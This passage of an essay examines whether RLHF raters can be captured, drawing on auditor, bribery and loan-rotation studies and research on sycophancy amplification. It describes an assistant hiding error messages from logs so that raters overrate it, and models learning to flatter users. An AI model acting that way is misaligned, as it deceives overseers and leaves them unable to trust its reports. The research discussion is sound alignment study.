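- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the most accurate half $1,050.

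Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the treatment group than under the old system. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories in the treatment group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through large cuts at the dirtiest ones.

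Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The pollution levels that auditors reported for the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but the researchers did not randomize this change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. With back-checks alone, for instance, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency as long as factories hired the auditors.

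This did not depend on a revolving door, because the auditors wanted the factory's next contract rather than a job there. A data company that hopes to keep a developer's business is in much the same position.

| | Auditors, old system | Auditors, reformed system | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer or its data company |
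| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The developer, usually through a data company |
| Who checks the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers | The developer, the data company or other contractors |
| What the check compares with | Usually nothing | A new physical measurement | Often another judgement |

The model neither pays nor chooses raters, so their relationship to it already has much of what the reform introduced, but their relationship to the developer is closer to the old system.

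How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings. During training, the developer is like the pollution regulator, which needs accurate readings to act on. If it uses the ratings to persuade customers or the public that a model is safe, it is like the factory, and random assignment and a central pool would be useful reforms.

Back-checks would be harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat used the same technology to measure the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor, and their result did not depend on what the auditor believed. A reviewer who checks a rater's choice between two long answers usually has only those answers to read, and may find the wrong one convincing for the same reasons the rater did.

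## What rotating, screening and replacing raters can correct

The argument that a lack of future industry jobs protects feedback from capture also relies on developers' power to rotate, screen and replace raters. How much these measures help depends on what is wrong with the ratings. The best evidence on rotation comes from bribery experiments and bank lending, where the aim is to stop people from doing favours or hiding mistakes.

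### Rotation and bribery

In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate officials in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn. Each session had 18 participants, mostly students, with half playing firms and half playing officials. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer its official a bribe of up to 9 talers. If the official accepted, they received three times the amount offered, and there was a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings. The official then chose between an honest option and a harmful one. The honest option paid the firm and the official 36 talers each. The harmful option paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants.

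If the firm paid a bribe of 6 talers and the official then chose the harmful option, each ended up with 48 talers, a gain of 12, while the others lost 48 in total. But an official who took the bribe and then chose the honest option would end up with 54. In a single meeting, an official who cared only about money would therefore break the deal, and a firm that expected this would offer nothing. With a permanent partner, the official had a reason to keep the deal, because the firm could pay again in the next round.

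Abbink gave 54 participants a random partner in every round and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment.

| | Fixed pairs | Random partners |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds in which the official chose the harmful option | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra bribe offered after a harmful decision, compared with after an honest one | 3.43 | 1.20 |

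Rotation cut harmful decisions by two-thirds, but some officials still returned favours to strangers. Abbink did not model the costs of rotation, such as retraining, and no real office could give every firm a new official each time.

Later experiments found that rotation had a clearer effect on officials than on firms. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when their partners were strangers.

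A model in training can't pay a rater in the next round for favorable scores, so rotating raters would change little in that relationship. Rotation could help if a project manager gave more hours to raters whose scores pleased the client, but raters would have to move to a different manager, not just to another task under the same one.

### Rotation and hidden bad news

Rotation can also discourage people from hiding problems that their successor might find. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 borrowing firms at a multinational bank in Argentina. The officers recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated its risk every month, from 1 (lowest) to 5. A bad rating could make the officer's own recommendation look like a mistake. The bank's policy was to move officers to other firms after about three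 years, so they could predict when a successor would take over.

During an officer's first two years with a firm, the officer's ratings of it became more optimistic than other banks' ratings and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when rotation was close, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

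The ratings also improved when the bank left the officer in place, so the prospect of a successor was enough. Ratings that the bank's computer generated from the firms' financial data showed no such pattern, which suggests that the officers' reporting had changed rather than the firms themselves.

The officers' careers explain why. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15 per cent fewer firms. If the successor revealed the bad news instead, the damage to the original officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors could report problems in their first six months without harming their own careers.

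Rotating loan officers therefore worked because they cared about their future at the bank. It had no effect on the oldest quarter of them, whose reputations were presumably well established. Most raters judge answers they never recommended, so they have less reason than a loan officer to hide faults. But a rater who expects to leave within a year also has little to fear from a successor.

The successor must also be able to show that the earlier report was wrong. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) examined crop loans from an Indian bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers kept no financial records and had to repay each loan in a single payment after 12 months. When a loan failed, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had neglected the loan.

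Here rotation made things worse. Loans that officers made in their last six months at a branch were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18 per cent for the last three months and 22 per cent for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that the departing officer and the successor both put in less effort because neither could be blamed. The bank did know for certain whether repeat borrowers had defaulted before. Officers close to the end of their posting lent less often to those who had, as we would expect if they worried about what a successor could prove.

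Ratings of tone, tact or helpfulness are more like the crop loans. A new rater usually receives new prompts and never sees the previous rater's work. A developer could give the new rater a sample of old comparisons, but if the two raters disagreed, the developer would still not know who was right.

### What remains after a rater leaves

A rater's past ratings stay in the data after the rater leaves and continue to influence the reward model, whereas any friendships an official has with the firm's staff stop influencing decisions in their old post once they move to another.

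A developer's raters might compare 10,000 pairs of answers and choose a confident wrong answer over a correct one 60 per cent of the time. If the developer then brings in better raters, who choose the wrong answer only 40 per cent of the time, wrong answers will still have won 56.7 per cent of all comparisons after 2,000 more. If the developer keeps all the ratings and weights them equally, the new raters need to complete 10,000 comparisons to bring that share down to 50 per cent.

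The developer could throw away the old ratings, but would need a reason to distrust them. Discarding all ratings whenever raters change would also waste the good ones, which may be the majority.

Training has also changed the model by the time new raters arrive. If both answers in a pair now contain the same mistake, choosing between them cannot penalize it. An experienced rater might remember that the model used to handle such questions better, or that it tends to invent references on a certain topic. A newcomer has to discover this unless someone wrote it down. Frequent rotation can therefore make raters easier to mislead, even though it makes bribery harder.

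### Errors that more raters cannot average out

Developers often collect several ratings of the same answer and average them, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. This works less well when raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose N raters each give an answer a score, and compare each score with the one the answer deserves. A rater's error has three parts:

- a bias, b, which is the same for every rater and every answer of a certain kind, such as half a point too much for any answer that sounds confident;
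- a shared error, which varies from one answer to the next but affects all the raters of an answer alike, for instance because they all misread the same instruction;
- an individual error, such as a lapse of attention.

The shared and individual errors average zero over many answers, and together they have a variance of σ² (sigma squared). The symbol ρ (rho) is the proportion of this variance that is shared, which is also the correlation between two raters' errors. The average squared error of the group's mean score is then

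b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Only the last term gets smaller as the developer adds raters. The table uses σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2.

| Raters per answer | Variance part | Total error if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 5 | 0.360 | 0.610 |
| 50 | 0.216 | 0.466 |
| 500 | 0.202 | 0.452 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 0.450 |

Going from 5 raters to 50 reduces the variance part by 40 per cent. Adding more raters beyond that achieves almost nothing, because the variance part cannot fall below 0.2. The bias contributes 0.25 in every row.

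Swapping raters leaves the error unchanged if the new ones come from the same pool and follow the same instructions. Varying the conditions helps more. If the developer splits the 50 raters into two groups whose shared errors are unrelated, perhaps because separate teams trained them, the variance part of the error falls from 0.216 to 0.116. A bias that affects both groups still adds 0.25 to the total.

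*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the same reasoning about correlated raters. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. Their ratings carry only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF raters, so the real loss of information could be much smaller or larger.

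They also suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may begin to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and put off giving advice. If a fifth of all ratings came from strained raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such answers, the overall share of ratings favouring those answers would rise by 3 points, for instance from 50 to 53 per cent. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias. If raters all worked under the same conditions, they might also agree with each other, and checks based on agreement would then miss the problem.

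Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from people who compare answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether raters' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing material. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable within working sessions, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions.

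If they are right, rotating raters away from distressing tasks before the strain builds up might prevent the bias. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest that people may carry strain from safety labelling into later comparison work, so a developer that rotated raters between the two could spread the bias to ratings that would otherwise be free of it.

### Screening for agreement

Screening can reduce individual errors by removing careless raters. When tasks don't have verified answers, the obvious way to find these raters is to look for those who often disagree with the others.

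*Rethinking Crowd Sourcing for Semantic Similarity* (2021) describes a simple way to screen annotators, used in a project where people scored how similar two sentences were in meaning. The researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high, and dropped anyone who contradicted the other two annotators in more than half of the cases where those two agreed. Someone who chose evenly at random among the three levels would contradict them about two-thirds of the time and be dropped. The researchers also dropped people who took much longer than average, which could remove annotators who stopped to look things up.

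Agreement between raters can also mislead when they choose between two answers. Suppose typical raters pick the better answer 90 per cent of the time on ordinary tasks but only 20 per cent of the time on misleading ones, where the wrong answer is more convincing. Suppose also that a specialist always picks the better answer. The table shows how often a typical rater and a specialist would each contradict two typical raters who agreed.

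| Rater | Ordinary tasks | Misleading tasks | A mix with 40% misleading tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 11% | 24% | 15% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Specialist | 1% | 94% | 34% |

If the developer dropped everyone who disagreed more than 30 per cent of the time, screening on ordinary tasks would remove the guesser and keep the specialist, who would have the best record of all. Screening on the mixed tasks would remove them both.

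Removing specialists makes the feedback less accurate on the misleading tasks. If specialists made up a tenth of the raters and everyone else was typical, 28 per cent of the choices on those tasks would go to the correct answer. Without the specialists, that share would fall to 20 per cent, and the wrong answer's lead in the reward model's scores would grow from 0.94 to 1.39. The remaining raters would also agree with each other more, so the data would look cleaner.

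In this example, the rule removes a specialist only if misleading tasks exceed about 35 per cent of the work. That share is unlikely in a general mix of questions but more plausible in a batch on tax law or medicine.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested a range of methods for filtering out spammers (people who submit worthless answers) on tasks where opinions legitimately differ. The methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of the spammers. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5 per cent of annotators. When they removed more, every method moved the average label further from the true average.

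Most spammers' answers looked statistically like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, whereas many filters look for randomness. The results show that disagreement is a poor sign of carelessness. But these tasks were matters of opinion, so we cannot infer how often filters remove people who have noticed a factual error.

A developer can screen for the ability to find errors instead. It could show applicants answers containing expert-confirmed mistakes that most people miss, and hire the applicants who catch them. A typical gold question, by contrast, has an answer almost everyone would agree on. Such an error-finding test could reduce b, but only for the kinds of mistake it included.

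### Replacing raters

Once a check has identified a careless rater, the developer can easily replace them, probably with someone more careful. Replacing a rater who believes a wrong answer is harder. If 80 per cent of the available people would make the same mistake, the developer would have to try five recruits on average to find one who would not.

To recognize a rater who judges correctly, the developer would need to know the right answer. It could test raters on old questions with known answers to find people who are good at a whole class of problem, such as misleading statistics. Without known answers, it may replace raters who disagree with its expectations. The GlobalLogic dismissals, whatever their cause, apparently had nothing to do with the accuracy of anyone's ratings, and replacing people for unrelated reasons does not make their successors less biased.

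Replacement helps most when the new raters know something the old ones did not. A pharmacist may recognize an unsafe dose that nearly all generalists would accept, which reduces b for questions about medicines. Hiring the pharmacist may do nothing about confident errors in law, where the pharmacist is also a generalist.

### Experts, time and clear instructions

The strongest argument for managing raters well is that a developer can hire experts, give them enough time to check an answer, and name a known bias in their instructions. But that time is expensive. At $50 an hour, 10,000 comparisons cost about $42,000 if each takes five minutes (about $4.17 each) and $250,000 if each takes half an hour ($25 each).

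To measure the bias, the developer needs careful ratings for only a sample of the answers. For $12,500, it could have experts spend half an hour on each of 500 answers chosen at random, then compare their scores with the quick ones. If the difference between the two scores typically varied by about a point from answer to answer, the comparison would estimate the average bias to within about 0.1 of a point. The developer could then correct the quick ratings or change the instructions. But if the experts share the bias, the two sets of scores will agree and the developer will wrongly conclude that there is no bias.

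OpenAI already tells contractors to look for one known bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to affirm whatever the user believes. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), by a 404 Media journalist, describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and rate its replies. Internal documents show them training it to be less sycophantic. OpenAI has good reason to worry about this, since several lawsuits allege that 4o, an earlier and very sycophantic model, contributed to users' suicides.

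*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes how contractors rate replies. A contractor reads the user's prompt and writes a short summary of what the person wants. They then assess four replies, marking at least three passages in each and explaining what is good or bad about them, and score each reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (nearly perfect). A contractor who has to explain specific passages cannot easily guess, and a reviewer can check the explanations as well as the score.

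Contractors are also better placed than users to notice flattery. A user told that their business plan is brilliant may enjoy the compliment and approve of the reply. A contractor has no stake in the plan and can notice that the praise is excessive, particularly if instructed to look for it. Being outside the conversation probably helps raters more here than lacking a career in the industry.

But raters who don't check facts can't detect some sycophancy. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the project does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, though other teams may do that. A contractor can spot flattery from the wording alone, but if a user states a plausible falsehood about a medicine and the model politely agrees, the reply may look correct to anyone who doesn't know the claim is false.

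One contractor earning more than $50 an hour still complained that the rules changed constantly and often conflicted. Unclear rules can add to the errors that raters share, since hundreds of people may misread the same sentence in the same way. Raters may also overcorrect and mark down replies that agree with a user who is right. Overcorrection can still be an improvement on the original bias. If the instructions turned a bias of 0.5 points in favour of agreement into a bias of 0.2 points against it, b² would fall from 0.25 to 0.04.

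Instructions like these can only cover biases that someone has already found. Sycophancy is relatively easy to describe, and a developer can test for it by posing the same question as if from users with opposite opinions. If raters are too trusting of some form of argument that nobody has thought to test, the developer can't warn them about it and, because the raters largely agree with each other, will see no reason to look for it.

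## How training exploits raters' errors without offering them anything

If many raters are slightly too trusting of the same kind of answer, such as one that agrees with the user, they will choose it a little more often than they should. The reward model then scores such answers slightly higher, and training can make the model give them far more often. This requires no bribe, no plan by the model, and no contact between the model and the raters.

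### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to a prompt. In the standard form of RLHF, training seeks high rewards but also limits how far the model moves from the policy it started with, the base policy. The ideal solution to this trade-off has a simple formula:

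new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(βr).

Here r is the answer's reward, and ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The number β (beta) stands for optimization pressure. At β = 0 the policy stays the same, and the higher β is, the more the new policy concentrates on high-reward answers.

In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. It can't. Some of a model's answers will agree with the user, and others will correct the mistake. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer 62 per cent of the time, which is a reward gap of about 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the base policy's answers are agreeable, and that rewards are equal within each group. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.5β).

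| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 96% |

At β = 4 the model agrees with the mistake 76 per cent of the time, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement. This happens even though the reward model predicts the raters' choices correctly.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The change in how often a behaviour occurs equals its covariance with the weight exp(βr) across the base policy's answers, divided by the average weight. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average weight than answers that don't. In the example at β = 2, corrections have a weight of 1 and agreeable answers a weight of 2.72, so the average weight is 1.52. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72, or 0.36. Dividing this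 by 1.52 gives a rise of 24 percentage points in agreeable answers, from 30 to 54 per cent.

Because the effect depends on the product 0.3 × 0.7, it is largest when the base policy gives the two kinds of answer about equally often. If only 1 per cent of its answers agreed with the mistake, the share at β = 4 would be 7 per cent. But rare answers can still become the majority if raters prefer them strongly enough. If raters preferred a certain kind of false argument to a correct answer 95 per cent of the time, the reward gap would be about three points. If that kind of argument made up one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers, it would make up 94 per cent at β = 4. A developer that sampled a few hundred answers before training would probably not have seen one.

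A developer can also apply pressure without further training, by having the model write N answers and returning the one with the highest reward. With the same starting figures, the best of four answers is agreeable unless all four are corrections, so the share of agreeable answers returned is 1 − 0.7⁴, again 76 per cent. The size of the reward gap makes no difference here, because only the ranking counts. In practice the two groups' rewards overlap, so a small gap has a smaller effect.

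### Which biases raise the reward

To identify which rater biases create a reward gap, Shapira and colleagues pair every agreeable answer with every correction and take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeable one. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between its chance of winning and its chance of losing. If the average over all pairs is positive, agreeable answers receive a higher reward on average, and light training makes them more common. This result assumes unlimited ratings and rater choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model. If the choices fit only roughly, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

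Training doesn't always make agreement more common, even when raters prefer it most of the time. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeable answers are subtle and beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, while the rest are blatant flattery and win only 1 per cent. Raters then prefer the agreeable answer in 54 per cent of all pairs, but the blatant answers lose so heavily that the average log-odds are slightly negative, about −0.09. Very light training would therefore make agreement a little rarer.

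Stronger training would have the opposite effect. At β = 4, blatant flattery has almost disappeared because raters catch it, but subtle flattery, which they miss, has raised the share of agreeable answers from 30 to 66 per cent. A developer that checked only for obvious flattery would think the model had improved.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeable answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's false belief and think the answer is correct. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. If so, contractors who read other people's conversations would be less biased than users, but a contractor who shares a user's belief that muscle turns into fat will still reward, in good faith, an answer that repeats it.

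### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often reward models favour answers that agree with a mistake. They took questions from factual tests and added either a wrong guess from the user or the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

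On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeable answers had the higher average reward. The three reward models gave similar results despite large differences in size. The researchers then had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and selected the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

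These results are good evidence that a reward gap predicts which way a model will move. They are weaker evidence about where the gap comes from, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure the raters' own choices on these prompts. They also did not control for length or tone, so the two sets of answers may have differed in style, such as in how encouraging or assertive they were.

### Cues that raters share

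What raters reward determines whether training has a bias to amplify. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings collected by the developer Anthropic. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by no more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted the raters' choices, although raters also rewarded truthfulness.

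They also showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to people who had stated a misconception. One answer corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other agreed convincingly. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096. But training also selects for high scores, so raters may see similar answers there.

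Agreeing with a user is often right, and most early work did not separate justified agreement from sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three sets of human ratings, using a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries.

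The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

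Even accurate raters could contribute to sycophancy. If most of the users' claims in a dataset are true, raters will rightly favour answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

Raters also respond to presentation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons used to train several popular reward models. Raters chose the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. The next table applies Shapira and colleagues' formula to these preferences, assuming that each feature starts out in 30 per cent of answers and that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly. For agreeableness, it leaves out pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable.

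| Feature | How often raters chose it | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 65.5% | 61% | 85% |
| More agreeable (HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena) | 59% | 47% | 64% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 38% | 46% |
| More agreeable (Community Alignment) | 52% | 34% | 39% |

Some of this growth may be welcome, since lists can make an answer easier to read. But a model can adopt any of these features without giving more accurate answers.

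Length is another such feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that raters tend to choose longer answers and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the ratings. Raters may rely more on such cues when they are short of time or the task is difficult. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a three-round study of chatbot answers, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues found that evaluators relied more on fluency and form as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The study changed the tasks and the scoring forms together, so it can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

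Groups of raters do not all share the same tastes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for features that predicted which answer won, after allowing for length:

- In LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 points.
- In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, a neutral and formal tone raised it by 9 points.
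- On Reddit, informal language raised it by 7 points.
- In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

The contrast between PRISM and Reddit suggests that a mixed pool of raters could cancel some biases, much as averaging works better when groups make unrelated errors. The penalty for uncertainty is more worrying because an honest answer is sometimes uncertain, though the feature also covers answers that dodge the question. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results mainly describe raters' tastes rather than their mistakes.

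### Errors the reward model adds

A reward model can also give a cue more weight than raters do. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the reward models' choices differed from the majority's in about 40 per cent of cases. On average, the five features tested had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's.

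In these cases the model gains reward for something that people mildly dislike. The raters' judgement is sound, so the developer could discover the problem by showing them the trained model's answers. This check wouldn't reveal the raters' own errors, because they would approve the same answers again.

A developer that knows about a bias can correct it without changing its raters. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the muscle example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the reward gap, and the share of agreeable answers would stay at 30 per cent. But the developer needs a detector for both the agreement and the false claim during training, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

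Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost. This reduced how often the models disagreed with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, so most of the disagreement remained. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure to others. It also cites evidence that two methods of removing a preference for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people had good reason to want a long answer.

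### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can reward the wrong behaviour even if they favour no particular style and reason carefully about what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when raters can't see everything a model does. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software on a computer, and the rater reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. An empty log could then mean either that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that the assistant never tried to install anything.

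Suppose the installation succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A success is worth 10 points to the rater, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −10, and a hidden failure −15, because it is harder to repair. A successful installation always appears in the log. If the rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an empty log conceals a failure, the rater will value it at 0.2 × (−15), or −3 points.

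| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −3.0 |

Training on this rater's judgements favours hiding errors, although showing them is better. Showing errors would score higher only if the rater believed that more than two-thirds of empty logs concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues found a similar threshold in their version of the example, and simulated training switched from hiding errors to showing them where the theory predicted.

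Deceptive inflation occurs when an assistant looks better than it otherwise would because raters overestimate it more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The rater is like a regulator under soft capture, who accepts a firm's report because checking it would cost too much, except that the rater may have no way to check at all.

Making raters more suspicious would not solve the problem, because too much suspicion causes a different one. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If raters assume that silence means the assistant did nothing, training favours long, detailed logs proving the work was done, even though the raters dislike reading them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work instead of discussing what to do next.

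Their main theorem is that if training produces an assistant that looks best to raters but isn't truly the best, that assistant must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observations. An assistant's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. If an assistant is worse than the best one but looks better, raters must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

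Collecting more ratings doesn't help, and neither does replacing the rater with someone who reads the same log and has the same beliefs about it. When Lang and colleagues took those beliefs into account during training, this led to the best action in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had not, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The method requires the developer to know what raters believe about things they can't see, and even then different goals can lead to identical ratings. A more direct remedy is to show raters more, for example by giving some of them the full record of what the assistant did.

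### When the same process improves accuracy

Training amplifies raters' good judgement in the same way as their bad judgement. If raters in the muscle example preferred the correction 62 per cent of the time, the share of agreeable answers would fall from 30 per cent to 14 per cent at β = 2 and 5 per cent at β = 4. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward was higher for corrections on most prompts. RLHF can therefore make a model more accurate even when raters are sometimes wrong, but accuracy can improve on most questions while declining on those where raters tend to be wrong.

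Sharma and colleagues found such a mixture in the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some forms. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings were not the only cause. In a harder test, they had a sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each misconception and selected the best. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would still have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25 per cent of the time, because sometimes no truthful answer was available. Selecting with the Claude 2 reward model produced one about 75 per cent of the time.

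The theory also assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that training finds the exact optimum. Real training falls short of this ideal and may introduce errors of its own. The values of β in the examples are illustrations, not measurements of any commercial model.

Tasks with checkable answers leave much less room for the effect. A confident tone does not change a proof checker's result, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Shapira and colleagues regard a reward that still favours wrong answers as a fault in how the developer specified the check. Raters' beliefs do not affect such a reward, although they still matter if raters judge how well the model explains its proof.

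Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't offer the same protection. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down values they expected to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. An AI judge has no career to protect either, but its instructions can still lead it to reward agreement where a correction is needed.

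## Experiments with evaluators paid to be right

Training can make a model better at getting wrong answers approved, but people who lose money by approving them might still notice the mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this with evaluators who had no stake in the model and earned more for correct judgments. No other experiment tests the argument for raters more closely, although later researchers have found serious problems with how the models were trained.

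### A price for every mistake

In the reading task, evaluators saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could also read the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on test cases they wrote.

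Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people for the reading task through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly in a trial, including readers who blindly agreed with the model and programmers who submitted what looked like ChatGPT's work.

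Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one. On the programming task, judgements made with full confidence earned the most if correct ($9) and the least if wrong ($1). Evaluators had passed a screening test and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had no career to protect, and the pay gave them a reason to be accurate.

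Wen and colleagues trained the models with three different rewards:

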